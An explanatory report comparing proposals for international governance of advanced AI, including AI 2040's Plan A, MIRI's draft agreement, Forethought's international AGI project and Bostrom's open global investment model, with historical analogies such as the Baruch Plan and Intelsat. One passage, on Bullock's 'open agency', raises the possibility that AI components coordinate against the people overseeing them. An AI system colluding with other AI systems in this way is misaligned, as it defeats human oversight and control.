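*AI 2040: Plan A*, a less restrictive proposal published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries act in their own interest. It calls for a deal among all major powers, with the United States and China agreeing to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). Companies would continue to train better models, but more slowly, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo.

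According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's contributors, the two governments would have to order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to the other's factories. They would also have to trace the chips already sold. Most of these are in giant data centres that use too much electricity to hide, and they could find the rest through customer records. The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could install equipment to monitor the other's work. The project thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop.

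Both governments would then cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI systems as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep these systems in closely guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Other countries would follow the same rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little real say in the decisions.

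The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the rest could still be dangerous. A country that hid 1.5% of a million H100s would have 15,000 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, these could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in two days and 10²⁶ in about six and a half months. The project calculates that a secret effort of this size would still need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation assumes the governments find the other 98.5%, which smuggling has made harder.

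This is one reason the plan does not aim for a permanent halt. Another is that agreements break down. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years. Better chips and training methods would also make secret projects easier over time. MIRI would address this last problem by banning that research, while Plan A is meant to finish the work before the agreement fails.

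| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt development until it is safe, possibly for decades | Slow it down, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| Limit on AI | 10²⁴ operations for a new model | A shared ceiling on ability, which rises over time |
| Chips outside the system | Clusters of up to 16 H100s | About 1.5% of existing chips, if the estimate is right |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining |
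| Last resort | Sabotage or military strikes | Each can destroy the other's compute |

### Getting governments to agree

Neither proposal can begin unless the United States and China consent, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed global control of AI. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, because no government would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from anything else. That may be true of leaders who believe the figure, but Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

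China would have to want a deal too. Plan A assumes it would, because China is behind and an agreement would guarantee it a tie. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts this. It puts the American lead at about eight months and points out that China makes far more batteries, drones and industrial robots, so Chinese leaders may not feel they are losing. A reply from the plan's side accepts that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but adds that the United States would have more reason to sign if China caught up. But both countries have to want the deal at the same time. Hatz cites research suggesting that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable.

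An agreement between two leaders would also need political support at home to last. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A relies on a president who can quickly take charge of AI companies, negotiate inspections and commit the country for a decade. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, including some from senators who see the American lead as the country's best protection. A president could make a non-binding deal without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

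The public might also object to being watched. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to the data centres that run nearly all AI, and by the 2030s people might use AI for almost everything. The plan includes systems that keep no record of what users ask. But by the critical essay's figures, full protection of this kind would cover 100,000 H100-equivalents, while systems with no such protection could use up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The plan's defenders reply that the deal could work with much more private use. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares chip tracking with the rules for controlled drugs, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while prices stay low. The comparison is fair for counting chips, but drug inspectors don't read patients' conversations with their doctors, whereas monitoring AI use could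 involve reading private conversations.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments proceed in stages, starting with steps such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing and the exchange of information about large data centres. These would cost little and would give inspectors practice, but neither would slow AI development.

### Vetoes

MIRI's draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and every decision would need both to agree. This is a sensible precaution for training, because a risky run does not go ahead if they disagree. But the same rule weakens inspections, because the council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

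The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, avoids this problem. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI agreement could copy that rule, though with only two members on the council, it would have to let either one start an inspection of the other. A right to inspect also helps only if countries use it, and no country is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 29 years, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

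MIRI responds to the problem of vetoes by arguing that the United States and China would not depend on the council for information. Both would continue to spy on each other, and the coalition's technical staff would have to share all their findings with both countries. A veto could keep inspectors out of a building, but the other side would then know where to look. This might be enough to expose a huge data centre, but it would be less useful against a small research group or a company that secretly used an approved model to speed up its own research.

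Plan A has fewer formal rules. In one scene, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American officials want to ban the method, Chinese officials do not, and the two presidents shout at each other on the phone until Xi gives in. The critical essay objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining, and that neither government would give the other such power over its economy without knowing how they would settle disputes. The plan's defenders reply that openness about research would be an improvement even without a procedure for settling disputes, and they invite better ideas.

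A neutral panel could help with narrow technical questions, such as whether a method makes a model harder to test. Neither government would be likely to let it decide anything that affected the balance of power. The hardest disputes may also be about the economy. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the hardest part of the negotiations will be the plan's limits on how many robots and chips each country may have, because there is no obvious fair way to divide them.

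### Leaving the agreement

Most arms treaties let a country leave, usually after a few months' notice. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, six months after giving notice, and accused Russia of having broken it. For AI, a few months might be all a country needs. It could prepare in secret, give notice and start a huge training run on the day its obligations ended.

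MIRI's draft agreement requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the country would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and afterwards it could still face sanctions or attack if it worked on superintelligence. Few governments would sign an agreement so hard to leave, and one determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips before withdrawing.

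Scher and colleagues therefore mention ways to make leaving physically difficult. Countries could keep their most important chips in a third country, which could seize them. Chips could also need regular permission from several governments to keep working, so that a country's chips would stop soon after it left. More drastically, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.

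Plan A relies on a similar threat, and the critical essay explains why governments might fear it. A government could destroy the other side's chips because it misjudged how dangerous a project was, or for unrelated reasons. For instance, China might gain an advantage from both countries losing their data centres if its economy depended less on AI than America's. Temporary permissions would be safer than a switch that destroys chips, because the two countries could restore service after a mistake. Hospitals and power companies that relied on AI would still need enough exempt chips to keep running until then.

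## International bodies that would own or run AI development

Of all the proposals, an international body that did all the most advanced AI work itself would come closest to a global ministry for AI. It would have an easier job than inspectors, who have to work out what other people are doing with their chips, because anyone else caught doing the most advanced work would be breaking the rules. The United States suggested a similar body for nuclear energy in 1946.

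### The Baruch Plan

Less than a year after Hiroshima, a committee advising the US State Department concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from secretly building atomic bombs. Its report, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the authority would have owned the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would have spread these plants across many countries so that no country could seize them all if the system collapsed. Governments could still have run civilian power stations under licence.

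President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that a monopoly would help inspectors, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any other such plant would be a clear sign of cheating (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He also wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research so that it could recognise new ways to make a bomb. National nuclear agencies would have been subordinate to the authority wherever its work required this, and an AI ministry would be in much the same position under an AI version of the plan.

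Baruch changed the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he insisted that violators be punished swiftly, with no Security Council member able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union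 and the Baruch Plan* explains.

Baruch made the Security Council veto his main issue, but it probably mattered less than he thought. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council's rules were. The order of the plan's steps was a bigger obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early on, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. If the plan had broken down halfway, the American military would have known more about where to strike the Soviet Union.

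Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. The United States was bringing its soldiers home from Europe and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

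An AI version would face the same argument about who goes first. China would have to show foreigners its data centres, and the United States would have to hand over its best models. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back. AI has no obvious point at which a government could decide it had enough.

In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi argues for a "Baruch Plan for AI" that would avoid vetoes by changing how countries negotiate. As few as seven states would agree to set up an assembly, modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution, and richer and more populous countries would have more votes. The United States and China could join only together. Other countries could start without them, but the assembly could not give orders to OpenAI or DeepSeek until both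 countries had joined, so either country could still stop the plan by staying out.

### CERN and Intelsat

Many proposals for a joint AI laboratory use the name "CERN for AI". Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of large particle accelerators. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN does no work for the military and publishes its results. It has no monopoly on accelerator research, and Germany, one of the founders, also has its own accelerator laboratory in Hamburg.

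A laboratory like this could give university researchers enough compute to study large models, but private companies could keep racing each other. Its openness would also be dangerous if the laboratory discovered how to train a superintelligence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a more closed partnership between the US government, its allies and Western AI companies to train frontier systems. The paper compares this to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, and rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable. The F-35 programme also suggests that the United States would hold the most power in such a partnership. Eight countries joined it in paying for the aircraft, but in 2019 Washington expelled one of them, Turkey, for buying a Russian air-defence system.

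The research organisation Forethought, which studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, prefers the model of Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, so a business that sold a service and paid its members a return is a better model than a physics laboratory or the Manhattan Project. Intelsat also gave allies some influence while leaving the United States in charge, so Washington might accept a similar body for AGI.

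In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat. Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which also determined how much it invested. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute about the budget, contracts or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

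Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The founders moved quickly because they were few and left the hardest questions for a later agreement. That agreement took effect in 1973 and limited the United States to 40% of the votes.

The Americans had expected to lose influence as their technical lead shrank. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grew instead, the United States might be less willing to make such a bargain. It might also be less willing to keep one. Intelsat always needed ground stations in other countries, but a government with superintelligence and enough chips might no longer need its partners by the time they asked to renegotiate.

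### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI" that would eventually build superintelligence. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would not be a founder because including it would make China less likely to join.

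Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold. Anyone exceeding it would need the project's approval and would have to show that the new system could not do much to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

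These huge runs are meant to put the project far enough ahead of everyone else that it could slow down at dangerous moments. The project would therefore begin by speeding up AI development, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control later. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid for such a run in proportion to their shares, the United States would contribute $520 billion and the other eight would together contribute $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average.

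Countries that did not join could still benefit if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would own about 0.9% and Iceland about 0.03%. If the project made a yearly profit of $10 trillion, that would be roughly $60 for each Indian and $6,700 for each Icelander. Dividing half the equity equally between countries therefore strongly favors the smallest ones. The project would exclude countries that broke the rules from AI-related trade.

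The security measures are designed partly to protect the other founders from the United States, which would host half of the data centres. Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and at least six would have to agree to decrypt them. This would allow six allies to unlock the weights over American objections, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Encryption also protects the weights less while a model is running, because the computers need them decrypted. American soldiers who seized a data centre might be able to copy the weights before leaders in London or Tokyo could shut it down.

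### Who could block a decision

Suppose the project has finished a powerful new model and the United States wants to release it. Under the proposal, this is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52% of the shares, the other founders have 15%, and 10% is set aside for countries in good standing. Later members and companies can buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares carry no votes, so the American share of the vote depends on who buys that 23%.

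| Who can vote | United States | Other founders | Other countries | Could the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% carries votes | 52% | 15% | 33% | No, it needs 14.7 points more |
| Countries buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% has no votes | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | No, it needs 8.9 points more |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% has no votes | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | Yes |

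In the first case, the United States and all the other founders would have 67%, just enough to release the model. If even one medium-sized founder refused, the rest would need votes from non-founders. In the last case, the United States could release the model even if every other member voted against it. It could do so whenever other countries held fewer than 11 of the remaining 33 points as voting shares. The United States could always block a release, because no group could reach two-thirds without it.

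Forethought also wants two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. Any four of the nine could then stop the release. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, those four might together own only 7.5% of the project. This rule would protect the allies more than their votes would, but it is missing from the draft treaty, which mentions only the two-thirds majority of votes.

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, since it would always have more than half the votes. The list of major decisions includes the choice of AI company, limits on the values the AI learns, and changes to the treaty, but not starting a larger training run. The United States could therefore order one alone, provided the run followed a safety policy that two-thirds had already approved.

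### A Global AGI Agency

Justin Bullock of the University of Washington would give China a leading role in an international agency from the start. *A Global AGI Agency* (2024), the Future of Life Institute's notice of a $15,000 grant for his work, describes a partnership of the United States, the European Union, China and leading AI companies. The UN would house it jointly with the IEEE, the engineering association that sets Wi-Fi standards. Governments would subsidise projects, test models and develop public uses for them, while companies would continue to make products for profit.

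*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) describes a scenario in which a global agency is the main controller of the world's only AGI. Bullock prefers an "open agency" to a single AI agent that pursues its own goals. An open agency generally divides the work among many systems with limited roles, so that people can compare their plans and choose between them. People might find it easier to see where such a system had gone wrong, but they would still need to notice if its parts were working together against them.

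Including China would remove one reason for a race. It would also require the American and Chinese governments to share control of a technology that each fears the other might use against it. Bullock lists international cooperation among ten challenges for his proposal, along with centralised power, resistance from companies and the risk of leaks.

### Could the project become a world government?

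Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first organisation to build AGI might end up governing the world, even if nobody intended it to. The paper assumes that the builders can make AGI do what they want. Somebody must then decide what it should do, and in an international project this would probably be the governing board. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control something that could run most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Other countries would keep their governments only for as long as the board allowed it.

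How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and whether the project needs anyone else's help. If progress were slow, or if rivals were only a few months behind, the board would be powerful but unable to dominate everyone. Forethought does not claim to know which will happen, but it considers the possibility of domination serious enough to favour a project run by several democracies, under temporary rules that they would have to renegotiate after a fixed number of years.

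In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) illustrate the case for involving several governments with a calculation. They assume a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the risk of a dictatorship is 20%. If four leaders would have to conspire, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

This works only if each leader's character is independent of the others'. A war or a political movement could affect many countries at once. If there were a 5% chance of something turning all the leaders authoritarian together, the risk could not fall below 5% however many countries joined. The risk also depends on the voting rules. In Forethought's project, six founders would have to conspire on a major decision if the founders' rule applied. If it did not, and companies had bought most of the available shares, one American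 president would be enough.

A commenter using the name Ebenezer Dukakis replied to MacAskill and Hadshar that national elections might become contests for control of the project, much as Americans often vote in state elections with federal politics in mind. The commenter argued that the world would then have a single point of failure, and would prefer a system that could survive several failures at once.

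Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) had tentatively reached a similar conclusion, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, because competitors can expose each other's misconduct and have a reason to sell their best systems widely. A single project could have checks written into its rules, but it might ignore them once it was powerful enough. The later proposal is meant to address this by placing keys and switches in nine countries. These would help only if the other founders noticed a takeover in time and dared to act against the United States.

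### Theft, China and the time needed to negotiate

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the best government security. It would also be a more valuable target than any one company, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. International membership adds to the danger, as when the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project with a British team and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Governments could instead require strong security at several private companies. Forethought thinks this might be enough to protect models from most thieves.

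China is the hardest case. A Western project might lead the Chinese government to merge its own developers and speed up. Forethought hopes that trade, access to models and a share of the profits would give China a reason to stay within the rules. But China would have to stop training frontier models in return for a reserved stake of less than 1% of the project, unless it bought more. Even if it bought all 23% on sale, it would have about a quarter of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone. In 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser predicted that any international nuclear authority would in practice be American, and Chinese officials could say the same of a project in which the United States has a permanent majority.

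Including China from the beginning could take much longer. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed a joint fusion reactor, now known as ITER, but its members, by then including China, did not sign the agreement to build it until 2006. Intelsat's interim agreements came only two years after the American law that began the process. If Congress passed a similar law in early 2027 and negotiators moved as quickly, an AI project would exist on paper in early 2029. That would be too late to oversee the first superhuman AI researchers if they arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues thought likely in their November 2026 update.

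Governments could gain time by halting frontier development before starting a joint project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines a global project as one way to end such a halt. MIRI's draft agreement includes the same idea. Everyone outside the project would remain under the original limits, so researchers inside it could work on safety without worrying about a competitor. The paper warns that this would take perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and that the finished project could become powerful compared with any country that signed the agreement. The plan would also depend on the United States and China agreeing to the halt.

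### Support from governments

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have endorsed an international body with a monopoly on frontier AI. The European Commission has used the CERN comparison for a much more modest project. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". The centres would help European companies and scientists train models, without restricting anyone else. Trump's opposition to global control makes American support for such a monopoly unlikely before January 2029.

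Forethought wrote its proposal mainly in case a crisis changes what politicians will consider, and it does not currently plan to develop the idea further. Such changes can happen quickly. The committee behind the Atomic Development Authority began work in January 1946, and by June a version of its plan was official American policy. But according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had by then lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

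## Bostrom's proposals and the place of a ministry in them

Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has made several proposals for governing superintelligence since 2014. In the most detailed one, companies would keep building advanced AI and people and governments around the world would buy shares in those companies, so countries would not need a joint project. Most of his main proposals need a government body with powers a ministry could have, though none is for an AI ministry.

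### Protective technology first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that governments should speed up technologies that protect people and slow down those that endanger them, so that the protective ones arrive first. He calls this principle differential technological development. For AI, it means learning how to control a superintelligence before anyone can build one.

A ministry could pay for safety research, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, and use licences to slow dangerous work. But officials would often struggle to tell the two apart. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The same method later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers, which intensified competition between developers.

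Bostrom also wanted developers to collaborate, because competitors who fear losing have less time for precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled this danger the year before. Collaboration is easier if everyone expects to gain, so he wrote that developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". For example, a company could promise early on to share any profit above $1 trillion a year equally among everyone on Earth. If it made $3 trillion in a year, each person would get about $240.

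Such a promise costs a company little while profits of that size remain unlikely. A ministry could ask Congress to make it a legal duty, but about 96% of the money would go to people outside the United States, who can't vote in American elections.

### The singleton and the vulnerable world

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) says the agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation. A democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent AI could be a singleton. A good singleton could end arms races, but a bad one might last indefinitely because nobody outside it would be strong enough to replace it.

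A national ministry would not be a singleton while other countries could build their own advanced AI. It might become part of one if it controlled the first superintelligence and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. Forethought raises the same concern about the board of an international project.

Five years after the book, Bostrom made a more general case for stronger government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments would have had to ban common materials and search people's homes, and they would probably still have lost many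 cities.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing terrible crimes, no reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

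The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible ways to make a vulnerable world safe, which it calls "terrifying": restrict technology, narrow the range of human motives, prevent crimes through extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom thinks general protection would need far more of the last two. In one illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour.

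A ministry could take narrower steps, such as requiring the most dangerous models to run only in monitored data centres, where customers could use them without getting the weights. This would resemble Bostrom's suggestion for biology, that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. A ministry could do little about a model that a foreign developer had already published, so the gap in global governance would remain.

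Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that firm conclusions about policy require weighing other considerations. One is that a government able to watch everyone could also crush all opposition. Monitoring a few laboratories and data centres is much easier to defend, because it would be useful even if the urn contains no black ball.

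### Criteria for judging a policy

Bostrom and colleagues want criteria that people with different politics could accept, so they ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities people already have, without defending one ethical theory. Someone who now gives little weight to helping the poor might give it more if helping them became very cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The income alone would require a world economy of about $6.5 quadrillion, more than 50 times today's.

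Some of their criteria concern efficiency. A good policy should bring the benefits of AI soon, encourage safety work and avoid chaos. It should also provide for what they call conditional stabilisation, the ability to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a global catastrophe. That might mean suppressing a dangerous technology, watching people intensively or even establishing a singleton.

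Other criteria concern fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so she should also share the benefits. The remaining criteria cover the welfare of digital minds and the quality of decisions, which should be made by people who understand the technology and can act quickly.

A national ministry could do well on safety and technical competence, but it would have little reason to help people abroad, such as the girl in Azerbaijan. Conditional stabilisation is also difficult to write into law. A secretary's power to stop a domestic developer for 30 days would be far too weak for a worldwide emergency, but it would be dangerous for any one government to hold a power strong enough to deal with one.

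### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) builds his proposal on existing companies. Under open global investment (OGI), one or more companies develop AGI within government rules, and investors from almost anywhere can buy shares. The model is for the period before full superintelligence, and he hopes people will have better advice by the end of it about what to do next. It has five components, and each would affect a ministry differently.

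| Component | How it might work | A ministry's part |
|---|---|---|
| Wide international ownership | Foreign citizens and governments buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country | Help to screen investors for security risks |
| Protection against expropriation | Laws or treaties rule out seizure and punitive taxes | Accept limits on its own powers |
| Stronger corporate governance | The board meets more often and has its own means of oversight | Set minimum standards |
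| Government rules, perhaps with a public-private partnership | Developers must meet safety and security standards | Write and enforce the rules |
| International agreements, where feasible | Countries agree on basic safeguards | Supply technical advice to negotiators |

The current industry already has some of these features. Bostrom notes that in June 2025 anyone with access to the American stock market could buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held, so most people could own part of them only through companies that had invested in them.

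Owning shares need not bring much influence. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of share that have equal rights to profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes. Suppose a company issues a billion shares in the following proportions:

| Class | Shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open to everyone | 900 million | 90% | 31% |
| B, for citizens of countries that accept an AI safety framework | 99 million | 9.9% | 34% |
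| C, for founders and other key parties | 1 million | 0.1% | 35% |

Holders of class C shares would own a thousandth of the company but have the most votes. The extra votes could encourage countries to accept safety rules, but if founders held most class C shares, foreign investors might get a good return and still have little control over the technology.

Bostrom describes a version with one leading company, OGI-1, and one with several, OGI-N, and does not choose between them. In OGI-1 the government could subsidise the chosen company, let it buy its rivals and refuse to license anyone else. With a long enough lead, the company could slow down to test a dangerous system without losing the race. In OGI-N, competition would keep prices down and limit each company's power, but a developer that stopped for safety might lose business to one that didn't.

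OGI-1 would require a ministry to choose AGI's only lawful developer and then regulate that company, despite having strong reasons to keep it from failing. The United States had a similar arrangement when AT&T dominated its telephone system. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission upheld AT&T's ban on attaching a small cup to the mouthpiece for privacy, but a court later overruled the commission. A ministry that protected its chosen developer could be just as slow to listen to outsiders who had found a safer method.

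OGI-N would fit an ordinary ministry better, since officials could compare companies and would not depend on any one of them. But the officials would have to enforce a pause on all the companies at once.

### Protecting investors from the government

Investors will not put money into a company that they expect the government to take over. A government would be tempted to seize a company that made huge profits while eliminating jobs, and could easily use national security as an excuse. Bostrom therefore wants officials to promise publicly that they will respect the company's property, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could also keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad, so a government that seized its domestic offices would not get everything.

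Foreign governments could hold digital keys to American data centres. For example, nine governments might send regular signals, and the machines would shut down if fewer than four arrived. Any six governments could then stop the work by staying silent. Forethought's project would use similar switches to protect its smaller members.

Bostrom also relies on self-interest. If politicians, business leaders and pension funds own shares, they have a reason to oppose a seizure. But they would also lose money when a ministry delayed a product or ordered a pause, and could use their influence against it. A government that had bought shares would itself have a conflict of interest, because its own safety regulator could reduce the value of its investment.

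In a later version of the paper, Bostrom argues that American property law protects foreigners better than international agreements do. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that Britain and the United States would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and the British had to build their own bomb. Even a ratified treaty can lose its force in American courts if Congress later passes a conflicting law. But the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it.

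He acknowledges exceptions, including the losses of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and asset freezes in security crises. Such freezes are a serious problem for his hope that shares would make rivals less hostile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. China would have good reason to expect the same treatment in a conflict, when it would most need a claim on American AI.

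### OGI compared with government projects

Bostrom compares OGI with a national Manhattan Project, an international laboratory like CERN, and a body like Intelsat, through which governments invested together in satellites.

| | Owners | Main source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGI | Investors worldwide | Private investors and public funds | Quick to start, using existing law | Rich people and countries can buy the most |
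| Manhattan Project for AGI | One government | Taxpayers | Direct government control | Excludes other countries and concentrates power |
| CERN for AGI | Member governments | Taxpayers | More acceptable to other major powers | International staff could make spying easier |
| Intelsat for AGI | Mainly governments, as shareholders | Member governments | More legitimacy, and profits that the US might not tax | Needs a slow agreement and a lot of public money |

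None of these models would stop rival projects without further measures. Bostrom thinks that if countries were willing to close their own projects in favour of an international one, some might also do so for a company they could invest in. He admits that they might find it easier to give way to an international body than to an American business. This seems likely for China, since a company based in the United States would still have to obey American law.

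He also argues that OGI would be fairer than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States owned AGI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because almost 96% of the world's people would have no stake.

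The difference is small, and it is based on the assumption that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. Founders and early investors hold large stakes in these companies, so actual ownership could easily be more unequal. Taxes would spread the gains further, but most of the tax revenue would go first to the government of the country where the company was based.

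OGI has a clearer advantage in speed, which matters if time is short. Companies can sell shares under existing law, while the members of a joint project would have to agree on votes, money and security before starting work. But OGI depends on regulation to make AI safe, and Bostrom leaves the details of that regulation outside his paper. A government that adopted his ownership model would still have to write the safety rules and find people to enforce them.

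### Criticisms and replies

Several readers on the online forum LessWrong objected to Bostrom's paper. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, thought OGI would legitimise enormous rewards for founders and early investors who had, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. He had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. When he commented, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

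Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, perhaps with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Someone who made $2 trillion would pay another $100 billion and keep most of the rest, so this only partly answers the objection. Another reader suggested making developers liable for near-disasters and requiring them to buy insurance. That would reward caution before an accident, though a ministry would have to decide what counted as a near-disaster.

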